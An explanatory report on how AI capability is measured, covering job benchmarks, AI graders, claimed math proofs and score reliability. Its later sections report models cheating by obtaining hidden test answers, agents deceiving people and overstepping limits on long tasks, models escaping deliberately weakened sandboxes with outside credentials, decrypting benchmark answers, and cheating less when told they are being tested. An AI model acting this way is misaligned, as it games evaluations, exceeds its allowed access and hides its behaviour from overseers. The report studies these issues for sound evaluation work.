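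With 240 projects, luck can move a score of 41% by about six points either way. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is much too large to be luck, but Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only five projects, which could be luck.

### Work that looks finished

In one of the architecture projects, the client supplied a scanned property plan, site photos and measurements of a bathroom. The client wanted a floor plan with dimensions, options for arranging the furniture, and realistic pictures of the new room. An architect would make a 3D model from the measurements and produce the pictures from it, so that they show a room someone could build.

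GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but its 3D model was a malformed block without any surface materials. A client who looked only at the picture might not have discovered the problem until a builder tried to work from the model. Fable 5's floor plan and model were the best of the three agents tested in July, but the Center for AI Safety says they still weren't good enough for a client to accept as finished work. When Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring, its picture looked much better than earlier models' versions, but close up, the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded.

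Failures were more obvious at launch. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions fell below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% included incomplete or damaged work, such as empty folders or videos that stopped early. A grader can spot an empty folder in seconds, but has to open and examine the 3D file to find that a picture doesn't match it.

AI graders have trouble with that step. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge meant to open both versions in the right programs and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work. The developers set the judge's threshold so that its verdicts matched the human ones on four earlier models, then tried it on two new models.

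| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

By these percentages, the judge accepted about 45 of Opus 4.8's projects and people accepted 20. Even if the judge's 45 included all 20, more than half of its acceptances were wrong. For GPT-5.5, at least 65% were wrong. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track which models are improving, but it can't measure how much of the work clients would accept.

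The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that the judge, like the agents whose work it judges, can't reliably operate professional software, so it misses faults that only show up there. The new harness may have made matters worse. Before the judge saw the work, agents had in effect revised it until an AI critic was satisfied, so any remaining faults were likely to be the kind that AI reviewers overlook.

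### Preferences and checklists

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on a wide range of job tasks from the US economy. Industry experts compare a model's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

A preference shows which of two pieces of work is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. If experts prefer a model's work half the time, its score is the same whether the other half is slightly less polished than the professional's work or contains errors that would cost a client millions.

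OpenAI now has an internal successor to GDPval, called GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test. Outsiders can't judge how significant that gain is because the test is private.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test that combines preferences with a checklist, or rubric. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey wrote 91 tasks, grouped into four multi-week projects. A task might call for a financial model or a board presentation. The necessary information is scattered across sources that include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other.

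Each task gets three kinds of marks. The first comes from a rubric of pass-or-fail checks on whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files and reached the right conclusions. For the other two, a grader compares the work with another model's and decides which has the better analysis and which looks more professional. Artificial Analysis combines all three into an Elo rating, a system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful.

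Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) rates Claude Fable 5.1 at 1662 and GPT-6 Astra at 1562. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, but that is only a rough guide here because the ratings include rubric marks as well as comparisons. No human took part in these comparisons, so even the top rating doesn't show that a model matches a professional.

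In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed a larger share of the rubric's checks than any other model, but it passed every check on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks.

A model can have the highest average score and still almost never finish a task. The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, with checks in place of attempts. The table shows the result for a hypothetical task with ten independent checks.

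| Average share of checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real checks aren't independent. A model that opens the wrong spreadsheet may fail six checks at once, and one that understands the task may pass them all. This clustering raises the share of perfect tasks above what the formula predicts for the same average. It also means that the average and the share of perfect tasks can rank models differently. A model that passes seven of ten checks on every task averages 70% but completes no tasks. Another that gets 40% of tasks entirely right and passes three of ten checks on each of the rest averages only 58%, but a manager could use that 40% as it stands.

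Missed requirements seem to be a large part of the problem. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the task's instructions, but about 40% of those that needed five or more other files. Artificial Analysis also found that weaker models most often failed to carry out the task at all, for instance by missing files or handing in nothing, while stronger models more often left some requirements unmet.

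The models differed in how often they looked at their own work. Fable 5 viewed images of its files about 21 times per task, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once in every ten tasks and often submitted documents without viewing them. The models that scored best for presentation checked most often, though being better models overall may also explain their scores.

### Epoch AI's own work

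Epoch AI has tested models on the work its staff do, by the standard it sets for them. The idea began with a researcher, Anson Ho, who tried to hand over three of his own tasks in February 2026. Epoch AI describes how each attempt failed:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's.
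- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey results that Ho supplied. Ho gave it two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, and still thought it would be easier to start again.
- ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied the text of an article to the publishing site Substack but made up the footnotes.

Ho counted a task as done only if he would use the result. He alone judged the results, on three tasks he chose because he expected them to be hard for AI, and he spent no more than an hour on each. He acknowledged that someone who used these tools more might have got better results.

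Epoch expanded the trial to 11 tasks and six models for the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help. Graders marked the work against a rubric for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

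Claude Fable 5.1 tied with GPT-6 Astra at 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have passed the easier items. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but included so much information that the point was lost. Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart from the same assignment.

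In Hong's November round, Epoch's staff marked the work by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

Most of the failures of judgement Hong lists are ones an employer would try to train out of a junior researcher. The models reused existing ideas when asked for new ones, settled for their first attempt, and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is particularly serious in unsupervised work, because a model that can't recognise a better version can't revise towards it. It is also a reason to keep people as graders.

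The test covers a single organisation with demanding standards. New employees also usually get comments on a draft, which the models in the October round did not. Feedback might have brought some of the work up to standard. Ho's forty comments weren't enough for Opus 4.5, but that model was much weaker than Fable 5.2.

### Why the results differ

| Test | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
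| GDPval | How experts rate the model's work against a professional's | GPT-5.2 level with professionals, early 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects that a reasonable client would accept | Fable 5.2: 41.3%, November 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks on which the model passed every check | Fable 5: 3%, June 2026 |
| Epoch AI, average | Share of the employee standard met | Fable 5.2: 82%, November 2026 |
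| Epoch AI, whole tasks | Tasks that met the full employee standard | none, November 2026 |

Differences in model and date can't explain most of the spread in results. Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better than the professionals on GDPval, but it completed only 4.2% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Graders on both tests compare the model's work with a professional's, so much of that gap must come from the choice of tasks.

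Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval's tasks are common to many professions, such as writing, web research and administration. These tasks mostly involve text, which models handle well. The freelance projects include animation, audio and 3D design, where an agent has to operate graphical software and judge what it sees or hears. These projects also took people more than twice as long, on average, as the tasks in earlier comparable benchmarks.

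Longer freelance projects don't seem to be harder for AI agents. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long professionals had taken, the agents did as well on the long ones as on the short ones, or slightly better. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

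A test of valuable work has to define "valuable". Kan, Megalaa and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on it, despite doing badly at software engineering. GDPx is a reasonable way to compare frontier models, but it shows even less than GDPval about how much ordinary work AI can do.

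Partial credit explains why Fable 5.2 can score 82% at Epoch without completing a single task. It also affects comparisons between models. With partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, gives an assignment a score of zero if it contains one material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable on that benchmark, according to IBTimes UK. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so scoring isn't the only possible reason the results differ, but all-or-nothing scoring does magnify small differences in reliability. In the ten-check example, improving from 80% to 90% on each check triples the number of finished tasks.

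Testers can also choose a rule between these two. *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, from People Managing People, describes an Upwork study in which expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each of 322 real jobs and labelled some of them critical or important. A job counted as complete only if the model met all the critical and important criteria, so missing an optional one didn't count against it. This rule is probably the closest to how a sensible client would judge the work, although the result depends on which criteria the freelancers thought important.

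The standard for accepting work can matter as much as the scoring rule. Epoch's graders judged one data-centre analysis good enough to accept from a contractor but not from an employee. A company might reasonably pay for contractor-level work if someone on its staff will finish it.

### Projects and jobs

The Remote Labor Index counts every project equally, whatever it is worth, so Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work, let alone 41.3% of jobs. When the index launched, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but Scale AI put their combined value at $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set. These projects were worth about $290 each, less than half the average.

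The briefs also leave out part of a freelancer's work. The professional who did each project supplied the brief and input files, and the testers checked that these contained everything the agent would need. A real client may change their mind, forget to send a file or ask for something that won't work, and many freelancers spend much of their time discovering such problems.

A client also doesn't know in advance which projects the model will complete acceptably. If each Fable 5 run cost $100, within the $150 budget, running all 240 projects would cost $24,000 and produce 38 acceptable results. That is about $630 each, roughly what the professionals charged on average. If Fable 5.2's runs also cost $100, each acceptable result would cost about $240. With either model, the client would still have to pay someone to find the acceptable results and redo the rest.

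Employees, unlike freelancers on a fixed contract, usually do many kinds of work, so when AI takes over one kind they can spend more time on another. An employer might respond by hiring fewer people or by having the same people do more, and nobody can predict which from a benchmark. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, whose staff write questions before an episode. If Claude wrote better questions, the staff would still have to understand them and ask good follow-ups during the recording. A model could therefore score 100% at writing podcast questions without replacing anyone who makes the podcast.

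## Solved research problems, demonstrations and users' reports

Every test described so far has a limited set of tasks, and its creators had to know in advance what a good answer looked like. Unsolved research problems don't have these limits. There is always a harder one to try, and no model can have memorised a proof that nobody had found. But developers mostly announce successes, so these results, unlike benchmark scores, don't show how often models fail.

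In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described how a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859. Claude improved a known result on a related question but failed to prove the hypothesis, and three months later the company had a proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. It equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points, and Bernhard Riemann proposed that these other points all lie on one line in the complex plane. If they do, that limits how much the number of primes up to a given number can differ from mathematicians' estimate.

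Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simple case, and he steered Claude towards the matching case in the full problem. Claude then made technical advances in areas Alpöge had not mastered, and he says he doesn't yet understand the whole argument. So the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone, or with a partner who knew less number theory.

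Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code without an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. The kernel could have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and these versions are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

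The kernel can't tell whether the code proves the theorem that its author announced. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone writes in Lean that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A careless reader could easily miss this.

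This part of the check was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted a statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted the result, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The whole process took a day and leaves no reasonable doubt that the hypothesis is true.

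### Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes forces between particles, including the strong force that binds atomic nuclei. Physicists use approximations to get very accurate predictions from it, but nobody had proved that the exact theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An unreleased OpenAI model proved this for the pure theory, which has force carriers but no matter. This proof is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the whole problem. The other half, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"), is still open.

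The model wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical language by September 9, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on October 16, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The written proof is 1,147 pages long and builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, as saying that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the model's main contribution was a huge amount of difficult work along a known route, though he sees no such route to the mass gap.

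OpenAI asked five physicists to assess the result. A computer could check the logic, so the physicists mainly had to decide whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work.

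Peter Woit of Columbia University still objects to the announcement. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement does not accept unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. His objection concerns the theorem's significance, which a proof checker cannot test.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

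Computer scientists had long assumed a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve one particular problem. This assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, affects what they expect of other tasks, in fields from computational biology to database management.

OpenAI announced a disproof on October 26, the same day as its Yang–Mills result, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI released the AI's output immediately so experts could begin working out what the result means. The disproof reopens the question of how quickly computers can do certain other tasks, but answering it for each task will take more work.

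### Fermat's Last Theorem and an operating system

In August 2026, Claude finished formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in Lean and filling in every step the original leaves to the reader. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so Claude did not have to discover whether it was true. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days. It finished before a project that Buzzard had led since 2024, which used a more modern proof than Wiles's. People gave Claude only occasional high-level guidance. But Anthropic had made several earlier attempts, and these supplied about 7% of the final proof, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

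Anthropic later repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2, and the run took 28.7 hours. The Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). Anthropic asked the agents to prove the theorem and 59 intermediate results. It gave them a short outline of the classic approach, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the earlier work, but did not tell them how to organise themselves.

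One agent took charge of the other 999. In the first ten minutes it set up a shared database for assigning tasks, exchanging notes and recording finished work. After 27 minutes the team had proved three statements. The lead agent then postponed 47 that its helpers considered too hard and put nearly everyone on the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of being finished. About 750 agents split it into 2,418 subtasks and proved it in hour 28.

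This second run used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the first. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million, that comes to $80,000, not counting the text the agents read. Many companies could afford that, but few have a job that splits into thousands of parts, each of which a computer can mark right or wrong.

Fable 5.2 also built an operating system in eight days, using more than 1,000 subagents (agents that take instructions from another agent). This is impressive evidence that models can coordinate a very large software project, but weaker evidence about the quality of the software. A tester can quickly see whether an operating system starts and runs programs, but needs much longer to find out whether it is secure or whether other programmers could maintain it. The code of Linux and other operating systems is also public, so the model had probably seen many solutions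 to the same problems during training.

### How to weigh a single achievement

A developer that tries its model on enough problems will solve some of them even if the model usually fails. By the same arithmetic as pass@k, a model with an independent 1% chance of solving each of 100 famous problems has a 63% chance of solving at least one. The developer will probably have a solved problem to announce, but a mathematician who brings the model one particular problem still has only a 1% chance of getting it solved.

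In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. This rate is remarkably high for open research problems, but far below the 45% that OpenAI had reported in an earlier announcement.

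**Human share.** Lean can show that a theorem is true, but not who had the ideas. OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat that as unverified until outsiders can use the model and get the same results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Only ten of the results came with their prompts. Without the prompt, readers can't tell whether the model found the right method itself or was given it, which would show very different abilities even if the proof were the same.

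People also contribute before a run begins. Balaban's papers contained much of the work for Yang–Mills, and the Fermat agents started with a list of intermediate results that led to the theorem.

**Computing cost.** Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result in OpenAI's October release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. Some of the best-known achievements took far more computing. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* that OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

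| Achievement | Agents | Time | Agent-hours if all ran throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | up to 10,000 | 88 hours | 880,000 |
| Operating system | more than 1,000 | 8 days | about 190,000 |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 28,700 |

An ordinary subscriber runs one or a few agents. On Anthropic's standard version of the Fermat task, Fable 5.2 scored 35% with the largest team allowed, so the complete proof was much better than its usual result.

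When answers are easy to check, agents can discard thousands of wrong attempts, and outsiders can trust the one that is left. Without an easy check, a team of 1,000 agents might produce more mistakes than anyone could find. A team's success in formal mathematics, where proofs are easy to check, is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do at, say, designing a company's strategy.

A reader also has to find out exactly what the computer checked. According to Xena, 290 of OpenAI's October theorems come with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. But the computer's check doesn't cover the argument in the paper, which is what people are trying to learn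 from.

Internal or unreleased models produced the Riemann, Yang–Mills and Navier–Stokes results, so these results are weak evidence of what a subscriber can get. The second Fermat run is better evidence for a buyer, because a version of that model is on sale.

One success refutes a claim that AI can't do something, but estimating how often it will succeed requires counting the failures too.

### What expert users notice

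Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Fable 5.2 and gave it a series of open-ended jobs, which he describes in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. For one, he asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. Fable read the device's software to work out how its lights, knob and joystick worked, then wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

Other jobs went less smoothly. Mollick asked for an enjoyable version of a literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first attempt was accurate but joyless, and its next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, which Fable then fixed within minutes.

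For a research project, Fable chose a question, found the data and estimated that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. Fable had also been told to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method before seeing the results. Instead, it kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

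Mollick defines AGI as AI that can match most human experts in most kinds of intellectual work done on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs.

Users complain mostly that GPT-6.2 Astra misunderstands what they want. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected users' reactions, concluded that the model has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, since it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what it has been asked to do. The media and software company Every tested the model before its release, and none of the testers adopted it. They found that it wrote worse than its predecessors and stopped too early on long programming jobs. Yet one user said Astra finished a mathematics project they had spent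 two months on with Opus 5.5, and several people get good results by having Claude give Astra its instructions.

Benchmarks tend to miss this kind of failure because their instructions spell out the task. Users see at once when a model has guessed wrong, done extra work nobody wanted or produced something too long to read. Epoch AI's graders noticed similar lapses of judgement, but few testers look for them.

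Users' reports are a poor guide to how common a fault is. People who are delighted or annoyed are more likely to post than others, and most try a task once, without comparing another model. They may also be unable to judge the result. Mollick checked the Auden site himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors, but nobody has fully checked the research paper. Opinions also go out of date quickly. One mathematician found Astra almost unusable at first because it refused his requests, but good after an update.

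Some people at OpenAI believe AGI has already arrived. Noam Brown, a researcher there, makes the narrower claim that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Mollick could accept that and still call the model jagged, because his definition requires expert-level work on most tasks. Much of the disagreement over AGI is about whether to judge a model by the hardest problems it has solved or by the ordinary work it still gets wrong.

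## Checking whether a score can be trusted

A score can mislead for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The tasks may suit one model by luck, the answers may have leaked, the model may have cheated or held back, or the grader may have made mistakes. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks. Checking for luck takes only arithmetic, but checking for leaks requires new questions, and checking for cheating requires someone to read what the model did. Finding out whether a model recognised the test may require tools for looking inside the network.

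### Chance

Evaluators treat the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The standard error is the typical gap between a model's score on the sample and the score it would get on the whole pool. For a score p on n pass-or-fail tasks,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The score on the whole pool of tasks lies within two standard errors of the measured score about 95% of the time. If tasks earn partial credit, the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error.

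Agents' Last Exam has 122 tasks from 55 industries, according to Snorkel AI, which helped to fund it, so an average industry contributes about two. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, but Fable's score covered only 113 of the tasks. The standard error is largest at a score of 50%, where it is 4.5 points for 122 tasks and 4.7 for 113. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is at most

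√(4.5² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.5 points

Astra's 5.5-point lead over Fable is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is 6.5 points. Two equally good models would score at least 5.5 points apart about 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from a 7-point lead for Fable to an 18-point lead for Astra.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the models share 113 tasks. A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the luck affects both scores equally and cancels out when the evaluator compares them task by task. Only the tasks where the models get different results then matter. If Astra alone succeeds on a tasks and Fable alone succeeds on b, out of n shared tasks, the standard error of the difference is

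√(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

The table uses invented results for 113 pass-or-fail tasks. Astra's lead is six tasks, or 5.3 points, in every row.

| Only Astra succeeds | Only Fable succeeds | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 17 | 5.6 points |
| 13 | 7 | 3.9 points |
| 8 | 2 | 2.8 points |

In the last row, Astra's lead is nearly two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that Astra is better. In the top row, the lead is less than one standard error. A reader who has only the two overall scores can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

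Running the same tasks again reduces the effect of luck within each task, but not the effect of which tasks the test happens to include. A tester would need 2,500 tasks to get the standard error of a 50% score down to one percentage point. Humanity's Last Exam has that many questions, but few tests of long projects could include that many tasks.

Chance is as likely to raise a model's score as to lower it, but the top score in a group is more likely to be too high than too low, because good luck helps a model come first. If five equally good models took a 122-task test and the chance errors in their scores were independent, the top score would be about five points too high on average. The real effect is smaller because the models all take the same tasks.

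### Contamination and tuning to the test

A test is contaminated when its questions, its answers or close copies of them are in a model's training data. A developer can also tune a model to a test without contamination, by training it on many tasks of the same kind. Both raise the score more than they raise the model's ability, so the score overstates that ability. As a result, a developer that keeps test questions out of its training data looks worse than one that doesn't.

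The best check is to give the model new questions of the same kind. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests and training material for AI developers, did this for GDPval, OpenAI's test of job tasks. Mercor compared scores on the published tasks with scores on additional tasks that it kept private.

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extension | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
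| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 went from last to first. Every model scored lower on Mercor's tasks, but that doesn't prove contamination, because the tasks may be harder. The uneven drops are more suspicious, since a harder test would usually lower similar models' scores by similar amounts. Opus 5 lost 9 points more than Fable 5, and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 14 more.

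Training on the public tasks, or on tasks much like them, would explain this pattern. But Fable 5 might also be relatively better at hard tasks, and these scores fit both explanations. Mercor's leaderboard gives no margins of error, so Fable 5's 2.4-point lead over Opus 5 on the extension could easily be luck. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that developers need new tests. Even so, scores on the original GDPval are a poor basis for choosing among these models.

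Fresh questions can also change how much progress a test appears to show. OpenAI built its set of recent software flaws because the older ones in ExploitBench might have been in its models' training data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, nearly four fifths of GPT-6 Astra's score, but its success rate on the recent flaws was only a seventh of Astra's. Contamination may not explain the whole change, because the recent flaws may be harder to exploit, but the older test still showed little of the difference between the two models.

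When testers can't write new questions, they can rewrite old ones by changing the names, the numbers or the order of the options. A model that can solve the problem should do about as well on the new version, while one that has memorised the answer will often repeat it even though it is now wrong. This method catches word-for-word memorisation but not tuning, because a model trained on thousands of similar problems will cope with new numbers.

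Agents that can search the web may find the answers during a test, even if their training data didn't contain them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. People had posted answers in academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where an agent's searches could find them. Anthropic also found cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

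Private questions reduce the risk of both kinds of leak, but outsiders can't check them for faults. They also don't stay completely private, because testing a closed model requires sending the questions to its developer's servers.

### Cheating

METR counts a run as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In June 2026, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count those runs in Sol's 50% time horizon.

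| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

Counting the runs as failures tends to lower the estimate, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting them as successes raises it, because finding a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could do the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model's limit.

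Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower bound, since any cheating that the reviewers missed still counts as success. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. This is reasonable, but it depends partly on the developer's own evidence.

Other agents cheat on long tasks too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that some runs of long tasks looked successful only because the agent had hacked the test or otherwise cheated. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. A long-task success rate is therefore likely to be too high unless someone has reviewed the successful runs.

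A reader who knows how often a model cheated can at least put limits on its score. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of tasks, and reviewers find cheating in a tenth of those successes. If the reviewers caught every case, the model succeeded without cheating on 54% of tasks, and it would have scored between 54% and 60% had it been unable to cheat. The same rate of cheating distorts a time horizon more, because a strong model's horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks.

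METR points out that the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. A cheating rate, like a score, therefore describes how a model behaved in a particular test.

Newer models cheat much less in some tests designed to tempt them. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 is also better at noticing tests, so its lower rate may not carry over to real use.

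### Awareness of being tested

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simple experiment on Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. In one version, the prompt began with an extra sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with the sentence |
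|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by four fifths. If Fable 5.2 also cheats less when it guesses that it is in a test, tests will understate how often it cheats in ordinary work. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. A blunt announcement is also a much stronger signal than the clues most tests contain, so the effect in a typical test could be far smaller.

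Anthropic reports its own measurement in the system card for Mythos 5.2, the document that covers the model's safety tests. An investigator with interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside the network, reviewed transcripts from automated audits of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that treating it as a test had affected a choice the model made.

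| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
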